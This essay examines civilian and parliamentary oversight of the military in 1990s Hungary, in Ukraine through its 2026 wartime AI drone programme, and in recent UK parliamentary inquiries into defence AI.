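A court case in 1991 was enough to settle which civilian commanded Hungary's army, years before Poland settled the same question. No Hungarian president asked the generals whether the defence minister should go. Yet Betz, whose interviews cover both countries, concluded that by the end of the decade Poland had established firmer civilian authority over the military. The Hungarian ministry employed proportionally more civilians, 46% of its staff against 33.5% in Poland, but officers still set the spending priorities and drafted the budget, and few of the civilians were in a position to challenge them.

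### A ministry cut to a tenth of its size

When asked in July 1989 who was commander-in-chief of the Hungarian armed forces, Prime Minister Miklós Németh replied, according to Simon, that he could not yet give an unequivocal answer. That December the government split the defence ministry into a small ministry that would answer to the minister and a large defence staff that would do the work of a general staff and answer to the president. The stated purpose was to protect the army from party politics, but many analysts suspected that the departing communists expected to lose the ministry in the 1990 elections and hoped to keep the presidency. The ministry had 1,348 people before the split and 135 by 1992.

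The arrangement failed its first test in October 1990, when taxi drivers blocked the roads over fuel prices. József Antall's new government wanted the army to clear them. President Árpád Göncz, as commander-in-chief, ordered the soldiers to stay in barracks. Antall gave way, but the commander of the forces later threatened to resign because politicians had turned the army into their battlefield. The defence minister, Lajos Für, took the question to the Constitutional Court. In September 1991 the court ruled that in peacetime the president could give the army only guiding principles, and that orders had to come from the government through the minister.

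The judges had chosen between two civilians, but the ministry and the defence staff remained separate. A 1993 defence act gave the chief of staff many key tasks and let the minister control the forces only through him. Senior commanders preferred to see the ministry as a supplier of administrative services. According to Betz, they seldom defied it openly and relied on passive resistance. Unlike Poland's minister from 1997, Hungary's could not bypass his chief of staff.

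### Who held the senior posts

Betz compiled a table of the ministry's leadership under its first three ministers after communism. The political state secretary was the minister's political deputy, and the administrative state secretary ran the ministry day to day.

| Post | Lajos Für, 1990–94 | György Keleti, 1994–98 | János Szabó, from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Civilian | Military | Civilian |
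| Political state secretary | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian |
| Administrative state secretary | Civilian | Military | Civilian |
| Deputy state secretary 1 | Military | Military | Civilian |
| Deputy state secretary 2 | Civilian | Military | Civilian |
| Deputy state secretary 3 | Civilian | Civilian | Military |
| Deputy state secretary 4 | No such post | Military | Military |

Civilians held five of six posts under Für, two of seven under Keleti and five of seven under Szabó. The number fell after the 1994 election, which brought the former communists back to power. They had little interest in defence reform, and they stopped and then reversed the move to bring in civilians.

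The table counts Keleti, a retired colonel, as military, but the 46% civilian share for the whole staff probably includes retired officers as civilians. János Matus, who worked in the ministry from 1995 to 1997, told Betz that most of its civilians were retired officers. If he was right, less than a quarter of the staff had never been career officers.

The date of the figure is also doubtful. Betz gives it for late 1999 but took it from Szemerkényi's *Central European civil-military reforms at risk* (1996), so it can't describe Szabó's ministry. It more likely describes Keleti's, in which case the staff was almost half civilian on paper while officers had taken over most of the top posts.

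### Why influence did not follow

Matus's colleagues told him that they did not expect reliable expertise from a civilian and that his knowledge of American defence planning had no value to them. This is one man's account of a job he found frustrating, but the officers who spoke to Betz largely confirmed the contempt. They attributed it to the parties sending them politicians' relatives, neighbours and supporters, who knew nothing about defence and would leave after the next election. One interviewee said 99% of the civilians were political appointees. If most of the civilians were retired officers, that figure can hardly be right unless the parties were giving jobs to retired officers too.

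A ministry can still function when its officials are replaced after an election. Betz points out that a new American defence secretary also brings in many new people, but Washington can draw on a large pool of specialists. Hungary had very few, and each new government replaced the previous officials and lost much of what they had learned on the job. Officers therefore had little reason to teach the civilian officials.

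The ministry also seems to have given its civilians a financial incentive to become officers. One interviewee said that people who joined found they would earn a third more as officers. No pay scale confirms this, but officers in the Polish ministry had an even larger pay advantage.

Better pay and longer service would have had only a limited effect, because politicians did not ask for civilian advice. Matus said that the parties kept retired generals as advisers and, when they had a question, wanted to hear only from the military. Even officials who had mastered defence planning would have needed a minister willing to use their analysis against a general.

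Szabó was badly placed to do so. He belonged to the Smallholders, a junior partner in Viktor Orbán's first coalition, and coalitions tended to leave defence to the junior party because the ministry was not coveted. According to one of Betz's interviewees, Szabó had about five people to arrange his travel and telephone calls, and perhaps one adviser. Only one of the six places on his advisory body was filled. Another official said that the minister had full legal power over the forces, but that it also mattered "what he dares to do in practice".

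The chief of the general staff, Ferenc Végh, described a much stronger ministry. When he was forced out in July 1999, he accused Szabó of running a 400-strong "shadow general staff" that advised decision-makers while army commanders were pushed aside. Both accounts may be true, since a ministry can have hundreds of planners while its minister has no advisers of his own. The ministry replied to Végh that the general staff had to merge with it "and not vice versa", and that it would quash anyone who opposed the government's programme. Betz thought the ministry was right about who should be in charge, but that its tone cast doubt on its leaders' competence.

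The first government decided on the merger in 1994, shortly before losing office. The second commissioned studies and then dropped the plan. The third was still trying at the end of 1999, and an official in Budapest expected that attempt to fail too.

### A powerful parliament with a six-page budget

Hungary's parliament had more legal power over the army than most. It had to approve foreign units entering the country for an exercise and Hungarian units leaving for one abroad, and similar rules applied even in an emergency. Zoltán Martinusz, another of Betz's interviewees, thought parliament wasted its authority by examining minor matters "in the greatest detail" while giving important ones only perfunctory attention. The defence committee had only one lawyer and some typists to help it. One would expect a legislature with so much legal power and so few staff to behave this way, because members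 can vote on a troop movement without help but need it for harder questions.

The defence committee also received little information about the budget. In 1997 the defence budget reportedly ran to no more than six pages, while the Polish ministry was giving its committee about a hundred. A single item, "Hungarian Home Defence Forces", accounted for two thirds of the money, and the general staff said it could not give more detail because of the reforms under way. The budget listed spending by institution and not by programme, so members could not compare spending with what the army could do. The State Audit Office, which monitored defence spending from 1995, could tell parliament whether the money had gone where the law said, but not why the army wanted it.

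Retired officers dominated the committee. They knew the subject, but Betz found that they more often lobbied for the military's plans than criticised them. The parties' advisers were mostly long-retired officers too, and most spoke no foreign language. Before the 1998 elections the defence establishment designed a short evening or weekend course on security for members and their staff, but members "did not have time or did not want to attend".

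The committee's debates broke down, according to one analyst who regularly watched them. Soldiers responded to politicians' positions by saying that the matter was a professional one, and politicians told soldiers who gave an opinion that it was policy and none of their business. Huntington had drawn the line between military and political matters to keep each side competent in its own field, but in Budapest both sides used it to avoid answering.

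Matus took up the same problem in *Security Sector Reform and Democracy in Transitional Societies*, edited by Born, Caparini and Fluri. He argued that legislators across the region relied mainly on government officials for advice, which risked putting an institution's interests above the country's, and that governments mostly disregarded the few independent experts. He blamed this for the slow pace of military reform. He also criticised lawyers, and said that parliament had passed act after act to cut the budget and the size of the forces with little thought for what kind of army should result. As an outside academic, Matus had an interest in saying that governments need outside academics, but he had also worked inside the ministry and seen what it did with advice.

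### What the British reviewers found

In 1995, at Hungary's invitation, management consultants from the British defence ministry began to study how the country ran its armed forces. Their review of parliamentary oversight and democratic control followed in 1996. Their hosts told them that the Hungarian defence ministry kept the military apart from the politicians and supervised the general staff "by continuously watching them".

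The reviewers doubted that it could. The ministry had only a limited role in making defence policy, and only the minister could hold the forces to account. The law made him responsible for supervising them, but the structure beneath him did not always let him do so. The reviewers also wrote that putting civilians into the senior posts would require the government's endorsement and the commitment of the minister and his leadership group. Betz reports that they could not detect that commitment.

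Kiss gives a more favourable summary in *Development of the System of Civilian Control of the Hungarian Military (1988-98)*. He taught sociology at the National Defence University, which trained the country's officers. He reports that the reviewers considered democratic control established, thought the constitution and laws provided the necessary framework, and found that the public was learning more about defence. They also listed faults and called for changes, including at government level. They wanted better higher education for the military and a strategy for gradually training every member of the forces in civil-military relations.

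The Hungarian ministry published the British conclusions in 1997, though it could easily have withheld them. The educational advice had the most effect. Ministers could approve teaching soldiers about civilian control without having to exercise that control themselves. The military academy became the National Defence University in September 1996 and opened its courses to civilians a year later, although Kiss notes that a higher education law also contributed to these changes. The structural criticism had little effect. Parliament amended the defence act's rules on organisation and personnel in 1996, but the ministry and the general staff remained separate.

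### Training civilians in an officers' school

The new courses were nearly the only way for a Hungarian civilian to study defence. According to Betz, no civilian university taught security studies in late 1999, apart from a one-person department of defence economics in Budapest. Civilians made up about 45 of the 142 students in the National Defence University's department of security studies, according to Matus, who headed the department by then.

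Forty-five students was a respectable start for a small country. Betz worried about what they would learn, since civilians are useful to a ministry partly for their different point of view, and these students would learn the same methods from the same teachers as the officers they were meant to question. But the alternative in 1999 was almost no training, and a civilian who has attended the same lectures as the general staff at least knows its vocabulary and can tell when an officer is using it to cut off discussion. The larger problem came after graduation, when the best students would be applying to a ministry that offered them less pay than officers and little chance of being heard.

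Western governments did not close the gap in skill between officers and civilians. Officers gained much more than civilians from NATO's Partnership for Peace in both Hungary and Poland, and Betz thought the gap may have widened during the 1990s as a result. Szemerkényi wrote that the few token civilians in such programmes gave only an "illusion of change". A Polish contributor to a Budapest collection on civil-military relations complained that the West trained people in everything from banking to ecology but did little to train civilian security experts.

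The imbalance had a practical reason. NATO needed its future members' armies to work with its own, which officers can practise in joint exercises. In *Civil-military relations in Central and Eastern Europe and integration with NATO*, Blackwell (2004) argues that the alliance led the assistance but was not equipped to support the deeper changes in civil society that oversight needs. In *Who Will Guard the 'post-communist' Guards?*, Zima (2023) also questions NATO's reputation as the main teacher of democratic control, based on fieldwork in Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic.

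### Mimicry, and a kinder view

Betz called the Polish and Hungarian pattern a "politics of mimicry", a phrase he credits to the political scientist Piotr Dutkiewicz. Because NATO required it, reformers copied the forms of democratic control "without seeking to understand the logic behind them". The result looked liberal and democratic but worked in its own peculiar way. Szemerkényi had warned of something similar three years before Hungary joined the alliance. She thought the early progress was valuable but often not sustained, and that Keleti's appointment showed what happens when a government loses interest in putting civilians in charge.

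Mimicry explains the token civilians well. A candidate for membership could show NATO a civilian minister or a percentage of civilian staff, but visitors would find it much harder to check whether anyone listened to them. Mimicry explains the separate general staff, which did the most damage, less well. Hungarian communists designed it themselves in 1989, before NATO membership was on offer, and later governments kept it even though Western reviewers criticised it. Betz also concedes, in his chapter in the volume by Born and colleagues, that the West had no single model to imitate, which complicates the explanation further. Parliamentary supervision of defence was weak in Britain too, and the capacity for informed public debate was limited.

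Kiss judged the former communist states relatively successful. He observed that Hungary's committee received regular briefings, and that the human rights ombudsman had examined conditions in the forces and found no serious violations of the law. These were real gains after forty years of party rule, and Betz would not have denied them, since he too regarded Hungary as a democracy whose civilians made defence policy legitimately. Kiss also counted the lack of knowledgeable civilian experts among the largest remaining problems. The two accounts differ mostly because Kiss gave most weight to laws and institutions, while Betz's witnesses described what happened in meetings.

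### A stronger prime minister and a weaker parliament

The balance between politicians and officers changed after Orbán returned to power in 2010. In 2015 he wanted the army to build a fence on the Serbian border by 31 August. Direkt36's *How Viktor Orbán decided to arm Hungary* describes opposition in military circles to using troops on the border. According to a former diplomat, they were neither trained nor equipped for the task. Orbán was adamant, and it is unclear whether anyone raised these concerns with him. The army finished only a wire fence by the deadline. The defence minister, Csaba Hende, then left so suddenly that his successor said it caught him by surprise.

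Orbán later signed a decree that allowed officers aged at least 45 with 25 years of service to be dismissed at two months' notice. CEPA's *Hungary's Sudden Army Purge* reports that Ágnes Vadai, an opposition legislator and former state secretary in the ministry, called it a "political purge", while others disputed this. The government offered little explanation, so it is hard to say who was right. Whatever the motive, the decree gave senior officers more reason to keep doubts about orders to themselves. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán's cabinet* reports that when former commanders and chiefs of staff issued a public statement, the defence minister, Kristóf Szalay-Bobrovniczky, replied that the ethos of chiefs of staff was to be loyal to the government "at all times".

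These politicians clearly had influence over the army, but parliament gained nothing from it. Transparency International's *Hungary Country Brief* (2021) describes a gradual sidelining of opposition parties in parliament after 2010, and its defence integrity index places Hungary in band D, indicating a high risk of corruption. A special legal order in force since 2020 let the government issue emergency decrees that overrode ordinary laws, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called for it to end because it further eroded parliamentary oversight. Even the State Audit Office, one of the few bodies that could check military spending in the 1990s, faced criticism over its expertise and political bias, as Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Horizontal Accountability* notes.

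James Sherr, a British specialist on the region's armies, argued that an army controlled without knowledge and judgement can be as dangerous to its society as an army under no control. In the 1990s, Hungary's ministers often could not make the general staff do what they wanted. Orbán could, but fewer people around him were free to tell him that an order was bad.

### Questions for an overseer

In the 1990s, officers wrote the options that reached Hungary's defence minister, whichever party was in power and however many of the seven top posts civilians held. A legislator who asked how many civilians the ministry employed would have received an encouraging answer, but it would have been more useful to ask who wrote those options. For a program that picks out targets, the equivalent questions are who proposed the acceptable error rate and whether the minister saw any alternative to it.

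The next question is who can contradict that advice and still have their job a year later. Matus could contradict it, but nobody had to listen. A ministry that claims to have independent AI experts should be able to name a case in which they disagreed with the army or the supplier, and say what happened next.

Lastly, the legislator should ask which of the ministry's civilian staff will stay after an election. Suppliers keep their engineers and armies keep their officers when a government falls. If the only civilian who knows why the ministry accepted a model's error rate leaves with the minister, the next minister will have to ask the army or the supplier for the reason.

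## Ukraine: from excluded civilians to a wartime AI programme

When Ukraine declared independence in August 1991, it claimed all of the roughly 700,000 Soviet soldiers on its territory. By February 1992, nearly 80% had sworn loyalty to the new state. Finding civilians to run this army took much longer. Poland and Hungary gave civilians senior posts, though officers often ignored them, but Ukraine rarely did. Betz calls this a "politics of exclusion", in which only the president had any real say over the armed forces.

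By 2026 the same defence ministry has changed much more than parliament has. It holds about five million labelled battlefield images, which companies use to train AI for drones, and for half of the year its minister was a civilian who had become known for a government app.

### A civilian minister among generals

President Leonid Kuchma appointed Ukraine's first civilian defence minister, Valeriy Shmarov, in August 1994. Shmarov had been deputy director of the national space agency, and Kuchma hoped that someone with his economic experience could fit the army to what the state could afford. According to Betz, the officers objected to Shmarov himself rather than to having a civilian minister. He reportedly called the generals in twice a week to berate them, and they withheld the support he needed. The chief of the general staff, Anatoliy Lopata, told a meeting of military instructors that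 the minister was incompetent, yet kept his job for more than a year, until Kuchma dismissed him in February 1996. Kuchma forced Shmarov out that July.

Betz blames Shmarov's personality more than his civilian background, but his isolation can't have helped. Only two other civilians held senior posts in his time, one in charge of procurement and the other of foreign relations, and colleagues criticised both for knowing too little about military matters. An interviewee in Kyiv said that Ukraine had a civilian heading the ministry but no civilian minister, because he had no civilian structures beneath him.

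Nobody had written down which powers belonged to the minister and which to the chief of the general staff. The analyst Pavel Baev, whom Betz cites, suggested that Shmarov may have preferred this. His administration was so undeveloped that a strict division by competence might have left him with a symbolic post. The gap in knowledge therefore threatened the minister's legal authority as well as his influence.

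Kuchma settled the division of powers between the defence ministry and the general staff by decree in August 1997, when a general was again minister. The ministry would handle administration and help draw up the budget. The general staff would handle defence planning and command, and the president could appoint its chief without the minister's consent. Poland, by contrast, had just put its general staff under the minister. Another analyst, Anatoliy Grytsenko, observed that Ukraine had balanced one part of the military against another, with no civilians on either side.

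By 2000 the ministry employed about 90,000 civilians, but they had no part in decisions. They worked mainly in areas such as medicine, finance and education, which retired officers mostly controlled.

Parliament had even less to work with. In 2000 its defence committee had 21 members and 12 clerical staff but no analysts, so it relied mainly on analysis from the ministry it was supposed to oversee. A committee staff member told Betz that the committee could not require the minister to testify and had never tried. Members saw the military budget only in outline. A Western defence attaché thought the budget was virtually meaningless anyway, because the army received orders without the means to carry them out. His assistant, a former conscript, remembered an officer telling soldiers to paint a wall without giving them brushes or paint.

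### What the 2018 law changed

Ukraine passed its first law on democratic civilian control in 2003. The defence ministry had drafted it, according to the Parliamentary Centre and the Agency for Legislative Initiatives in *Parliamentary Oversight of the Security and Defence Sector* (2025), a joint study by a Canadian organisation and a Kyiv think tank. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the war that followed in the Donbas made reform more urgent, and so did the wish to join NATO. In June 2018 parliament adopted a law on national security that President Petro Poroshenko had proposed. It received 248 votes, 22 more than it needed, as Ukrainian News Agency reported in *Rada Adopts Law On National Security*. The law reorganised the top of the defence establishment:

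- The minister: the ministry's senior leaders now had to be civilians. Parliament appoints the minister on the president's nomination.
- The commander: one general had both commanded the forces and headed the general staff. The law divided the job between a commander-in-chief and a chief of the general staff who reports to him.
- The chain of authority: the president appoints and dismisses the commander-in-chief, who is accountable to the minister only on certain matters.

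The last provision preserved much of the 1997 arrangement. The law guaranteed a civilian minister but left the ministry and the military command as separate bodies, each with direct access to the president. A commander who disagreed with the minister could still hope for the president's support.

On paper, parliament has substantial oversight powers. Its defence committee approves the annual and three-year plans for defence purchases and questions candidates for minister before their appointment. Members can see secret information connected with their work once they have promised in writing to protect it. This gives them wider access than the "need to know" rule that Lunn found in most parliaments.

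Ukraine complied quickly with the rule on civilian ministers, though not quite in the spirit intended. General Stepan Poltorak, the minister when the law passed, left the army that October and stayed in his post. The 2025 study describes a wider habit of "formalism", in which serving officers or people who have just left the forces take the ministry's top civilian posts and bring their military connections and patterns of behaviour with them. Hungary's ministry had also filled its civilian posts with retired officers, but Ukraine did so under a law meant to put civilians in charge.

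A few days before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, parliament passed the first reading of a bill to address this, with 317 votes. The bill, described in the Parliamentary Centre's *Draft Law No. 4210 on Democratic Civil Control* (2025), would have placed the commander-in-chief under the minister and let the minister annul unlawful orders by the high command. It would also have restricted the appointment of ministers and deputy ministers who had left the military less than five years earlier.

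The bill then stalled. Some members of the defence committee put this down partly to the clause subordinating the commander-in-chief to the minister, which looked like an attack on a popular wartime commander. One of the bill's main sponsors, Marianna Bezuhla, repeatedly criticised the military leadership in public and lost her seat on the committee in September 2024. Military intelligence, then led by Kyrylo Budanov, did not support the bill. Budanov became President Volodymyr Zelensky's chief of staff in January 2026, according to Chatham House's *Zelenskyy's reshuffle aims to neutralize political rivals, restore trust* (2026). The delay left the relationship between minister and commander dependent on the president, and that dependence decided a minister's fate in 2026. Still, there is a respectable case against rewriting the chain of command during an invasion.

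### Technologists from the digital ministry

AI entered the Ukrainian forces largely alongside drones, and civilians outside the defence ministry did much of the early work. The digital ministry, which the government had set up in 2019 to put public services online, played a key role in the "Army of Drones", a programme that buys and repairs drones and trains their operators. In April 2023 it and other government bodies launched Brave1, a platform that gives grants to defence start-ups and helps them arrange trials with the military, so that they no longer have to find a supportive general first.

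The Avengers AI Labs deal with a later problem, the shortage of data. A program that recognises vehicles needs many pictures of them in snow, at dusk, under camouflage netting and half destroyed, and someone has to label what each picture shows. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors at the front supply the images, many of which arrive through DELTA, a Ukrainian system that combines battlefield reports on a shared map. The defence ministry runs the labs and lets approved companies train and test models on the images, as The Record reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

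The ministry has said that systems trained in this way analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The 70% figure is the share of targets that the software helped to find. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a program could reach 70% while also marking many tractors as tanks.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had headed the digital ministry since its creation, became defence minister on 14 January 2026. He had worked in digital marketing, run the online side of Zelensky's 2019 election campaign and led the creation of Diia, an app through which Ukrainians carry identity documents and use public services. This gave him experience in building software services and getting an administration to adopt them, but it does not amount to training in machine learning or in war. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reported that parliament approved him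 at the second attempt with 277 votes, after he received 206 at the first, 20 too few.

Unlike Shmarov, Fedorov brought a team with him. His former first deputy at the digital ministry, Oleksii Vyskub, became first deputy defence minister, according to UNN's *Deputy composition updated in the Ministry of Defense*. Mstyslav Banik, who had led the launch of Diia, followed as a deputy minister in March. Fedorov's advisers included an activist with a large YouTube following and a specialist in military radio. Many soldiers welcomed the changes. An officer who had recently worked with the commander-in-chief called Fedorov "the hope of 2026", as Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Ukraine's new, young defence minister has won over many sceptics* (2026). In the 1990s, neither Poland nor Hungary brought in a comparable team with similar support from soldiers.

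Fedorov's term as defence minister lasted six months. On 15 July Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be in the new government, citing his conflict with the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who kept his post. Fedorov accused Syrskyi and the general staff of sabotaging his reform of mobilisation and of sharing out weapons unfairly. *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor 2026), an analysis for a Warsaw research centre, also points to arms companies that stood to lose from Fedorov's changes to procurement, and to the president's worries about a popular rival. A June poll had found that 50% of Ukrainians trusted Fedorov, more than trusted Zelensky. It is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

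Several thousand people protested, and some officers announced their resignation. Yevhen Khmara, then acting head of the state security service, ran the defence ministry until parliament returned from its summer recess and confirmed him on 19 August with 312 votes. He was still minister in late October. Khmara had spent years in Alpha, a special operations unit that carries out long-range drone strikes inside Russia. In *Defense Minister with Combat Experience* (2026), the ministry's own news agency, ArmyInform, praised his combat experience and his course in strategic management at the National Defence University.

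Khmara therefore knows from practice what a drone has to do. That is useful for a wartime minister, but it does not mean he knows how to judge the software inside it. He told parliament that he was appearing "as a civilian", having just been discharged from military service. His discharge satisfied the 2018 law, but under the five-year rule in the stalled bill he would probably have had to wait until 2031.

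### From the developer to the front line

Suppose a Ukrainian company has written software that lets a small attack drone recognise armoured vehicles and stay on course after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Its route into service looks roughly like this:

1. Requirement: the general staff decides what kinds of weapon the forces need. Front-line units can also create demand directly, because they earn points for hits confirmed on video and can spend them on drones through a market that Brave1 runs.
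2. Training: the defence ministry approves the company for access to the Avengers AI Labs. The company trains its model on some of the images and tries it out on others.
3. Approval: the ministry codifies the drone, which means giving it a stock number and authorising the forces to use it.
4. Purchase: the Defence Procurement Agency, which belongs to the ministry, signs the contract.
5. Use and updating: crews fly the drone, and footage from the battlefield flows through DELTA into the Avengers collection, where it can help to train the next version.

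Accounts differ on how much power the general staff has over drone purchases. According to Nieczypor, the general staff lost the right to name a particular drone or manufacturer in March 2026 and now writes only technical specifications. The ministry's buyers then choose among products purely by their combat performance, as recorded in a digital system for drone missions. But Miroshnychenko (2026), who edits a Ukrainian publication on the arms industry, wrote in late August in *Shells, stalled contracts, and no armor for wounded* that the general staff still most often named the drone and its maker.

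The most likely explanation is that Nieczypor describes the new rule and Miroshnychenko describes what happened in practice. Miroshnychenko reports that the new tenders could not start without specifications from the military command, and that by mid-August the procurement agency had received only a small share of them. Meanwhile, the ministry kept signing contracts in the old way. Whether the officers were obstructive or just overloaded, they could delay the reform by not writing specifications that civilians could not write themselves, a problem similar to the one Shmarov had faced.

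When equipment is bought on combat results, the records give civilians evidence that doesn't depend on a general's opinion or a salesman's demonstration. Naming a product in advance is quick, but it invites bribery, and some companies had used their contacts in the general staff to sell overpriced or substandard equipment. Fedorov also wanted to judge whole military operations by combat data. His critics objected, with some justification, that he was letting algorithms assess fighting without regard to battlefield conditions. For example, a drone flown by a skilled crew over open fields will score better than the same drone in a forest in the rain.

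Combat records are also a poor substitute for testing the AI. They show what a drone hit much more reliably than what its software mistook for a target. If performance is measured by confirmed hits, correctly leaving a tractor alone does not improve a drone's score. The company's own trials at the labs have a different weakness, because a model that does well on images from last winter may do badly once the Russians change their camouflage. Operational testing could find such errors before the drone reaches a unit, but in a war it is tempting to rely on combat use instead.

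That is understandable when soldiers are dying because they lack drones, and the army does learn quickly from use. But the errors are real. In July 2026 a Russian drone acting without human control killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first such case documented in the country (Cole and Wilkinson, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026).

Parliament's clearest formal opportunity to oversee military AI comes when the defence committee approves procurement plans. A plan can show how many drones the ministry intends to buy and for how much. But when a company retrains its model on new footage, the state may buy nothing new for the committee to approve. Members could use their right to secret information to ask for test results, but they would first have to know the tests existed.

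### Scrutiny under martial law

Martial law has been in force since 24 February 2022, and by January 2025 parliament had voted 13 times to introduce or extend it. Ukraine can't hold parliamentary elections under martial law, so the members elected in 2019 are still sitting. The defence committee meets largely behind closed doors. In their study, the Parliamentary Centre and the Agency for Legislative Initiatives accept that the subjects the committee discusses justify this, and note that the committee has published more about its work since late 2024.

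The war accounts for only part of the weakness. The last hearing listed on the committee's website was in January 2018, four years before the invasion, although members of other committees reported joint hearings in 2023. Many of parliament's temporary commissions of inquiry never produce a report, and some officials ignore members' questions or send formal replies without substance. The state audit body, the Accounting Chamber, had only five of the eleven members it needed in 2025.

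A 2020 law also provides for a special committee to oversee intelligence and security agencies, with security checks for its members and staff. Parliament had not created the committee by 2025, partly because lawyers disagreed over whether the constitution allows a committee whose only function is oversight. In 2023 parliament removed those agencies' activities from the defence committee's remit. This matters for military AI because the security service, where Khmara made his career, runs its own long-range drone operations.

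Journalists and anti-corruption investigators have provided some of the missing oversight. In January 2023 the journalist Yurii Nikolov revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias apiece for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv shops, and a deputy minister resigned. In August 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Bureau and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutor announced that they had uncovered inflated contracts for drones and jamming equipment, with kickbacks of up to 30%. The suspects included a sitting member of parliament. Weeks earlier parliament had voted to strip both bodies of their independence, but it reversed the decision after street protests and pressure from the European Union.

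These are fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and they worked in wartime against powerful people. But they concerned prices, which a reporter can check against a supermarket receipt. Faults in a drone's software are much harder to see from outside. Corruption and error can overlap, since a company that wins a contract through bribery has little reason to improve its model, but an investigator can prove the bribe without examining the software.

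### The agreement with Britain

On 24 August 2026 Zelensky and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement in Kyiv that makes Britain the first foreign country to gain access to the Avengers AI Labs. British companies and researchers will be able to train and test models on Ukrainian images. In return, British universities, researchers and technology companies will help Ukraine, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Britain had already put £500,000 into an AI centre under the Ukrainian defence ministry in March. In April Ukraine promised German partners data from DELTA and other military systems.

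The first pilot projects involve three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that the British government says will protect military bases from "protestors and hostile actors". Another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the data "for decision support and target identification functions", as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

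Ukraine has good reasons to share its five million labelled images. It needs allies with money and engineers, and the images are among the few military assets it can give away and still keep. More users may also find more faults in the data, and British researchers could give the Ukrainian ministry a view of its models that comes from neither the supplier nor the general staff. How useful that view is would depend on what the researchers test and whom they tell.

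The agreement also complicates oversight for legislators. A model trained in Britain on Ukrainian footage may learn patterns specific to the Donbas and perform poorly elsewhere. Ukrainian officials know how the footage was labelled and British officials know how the model will be used, so a parliamentary committee in either country could find that some of the information it needs is held abroad. The British government's announcement doesn't describe a role for either parliament or explain who will check models trained on the data. Cole and Wilkinson, writing about British military AI in general, call for mandatory testing and for openness about how the armed forces deploy it.

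### A stronger ministry and the same parliament

Fedorov's half-year gives some support to the idea that technically able civilians can close the gap between a ministry and its officers. His team did not need to know more about fighting than Syrskyi did, because the digital records of drone missions gave it a source of information that the general staff did not control. The ministry says it bought more drones in four months under Fedorov than in the whole previous year. This is the ministry's own claim and measures only quantity, but Shmarov could point to nothing similar.

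The same months also show that such knowledge is of little use to a minister who lacks authority over the commander. Shmarov was isolated and disliked, while Fedorov was popular and surrounded by people he had chosen. Yet both fell out with the country's top general, and both lost their jobs by the president's decision. When Zelensky introduced Khmara to the ministry's staff, he asked for "full mutual understanding" between ministry and army, according to the President of Ukraine's *It Is Important to Have Full Mutual Understanding, Real Mutual Support* (2026). That is a reasonable request in a war, but it could also discourage a minister from telling a general that the data show he is wrong.

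Ukraine's defence ministry has gained expertise that parliament still lacks. The other reading, that the expertise gap has moved from the ministry to parliament, is only partly right, because parliament's gap is at least as old as Betz's interviews. In the 1990s a civilian minister and a member of the defence committee both had to rely on the general staff. In 2026 the ministry can check the officers' claims against millions of images and a record of drone missions, while the committee still learns about the programme mainly from plans and briefings that the executive prepares. The ministry also runs the labs, approves the companies, authorises the weapons and buys them, so an official who found a serious fault in a model would be reporting it to people whose reputations already depended on that model.

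Bringing in technologists was still not a mistake, because a parliament has more to gain from a ministry that keeps good records than from one that relies on the army's account, provided it can see those records. Ukraine's legislators already have the legal right to see secret material, and the ministry already collects the data. Without any new law, the ministry could show a few cleared members how often each recognition model was wrong in the previous month and let their own analyst examine the figures.

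## United Kingdom: parliamentary inquiries into defence AI

Britain's Parliament is better equipped to question a defence ministry than the Polish, Hungarian or Ukrainian parliaments were in the 1990s. Its select committees, cross-party groups that examine the work of government departments, have permanent staff and can appoint specialist advisers. Parliament also has its own science office, and the National Audit Office checks government spending on its behalf. Both Houses have held inquiries into military AI. A Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023, and the Commons Defence Committee published a report on AI capacity and expertise in January 2025.

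The Lords inquiry mainly asked whether Britain could use AI in weapons lawfully and under human control, while the Commons committee asked how the Ministry of Defence could get useful AI sooner. Neither inquiry established a lasting role for advising Parliament on whether a particular system works.

### Who sat and who testified

The Lords set up a special committee for this inquiry, and it ceased to exist after reporting. Lord Lisvane, formerly the most senior official of the House of Commons, chaired it. Its members included a former chief of the defence staff, Lord Houghton, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, so it was unusually experienced in running armed forces. It took evidence from academics, lawyers, industry and the ministry, which also briefed it in private.

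The Commons inquiry began two weeks after the Lords reported. Labour MP Emma Lewell-Buck chaired the Defence Sub-Committee, which ran the inquiry. The sub-committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) records nine members at the first session, including Sir Jeremy Quin. Quin had launched the ministry's 2022 AI strategy as procurement minister, according to techUK's *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. That experience would help him know which promises to check, but he was also reviewing a strategy he had presented himself.

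The Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) lists eleven witnesses who appeared before the sub-committee in three sessions. The first session was for outside experts: an analyst from the think tank RAND Europe, an academic from Lancaster University and a retired air marshal. The five witnesses in the second session, nearly half the total, came from companies with something to sell to the ministry: Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Faculty AI and Palantir. In the third, the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, appeared with a senior official and a lieutenant general.

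The inquiry was about industry, and its five opening questions covered the ministry's priorities, the strengths of British companies and ways to help those companies grow. The committee deliberately left out whether military AI was safe, reliable and accountable, because the Lords had just examined this, and did not invite evidence on it.

Avoiding duplication is sensible, but here it left a gap. The Lords committee no longer existed when the government gave the Lords a vague answer, so it could not call the minister back. The Commons committee could have done so, but it had decided that the subject was not its responsibility.

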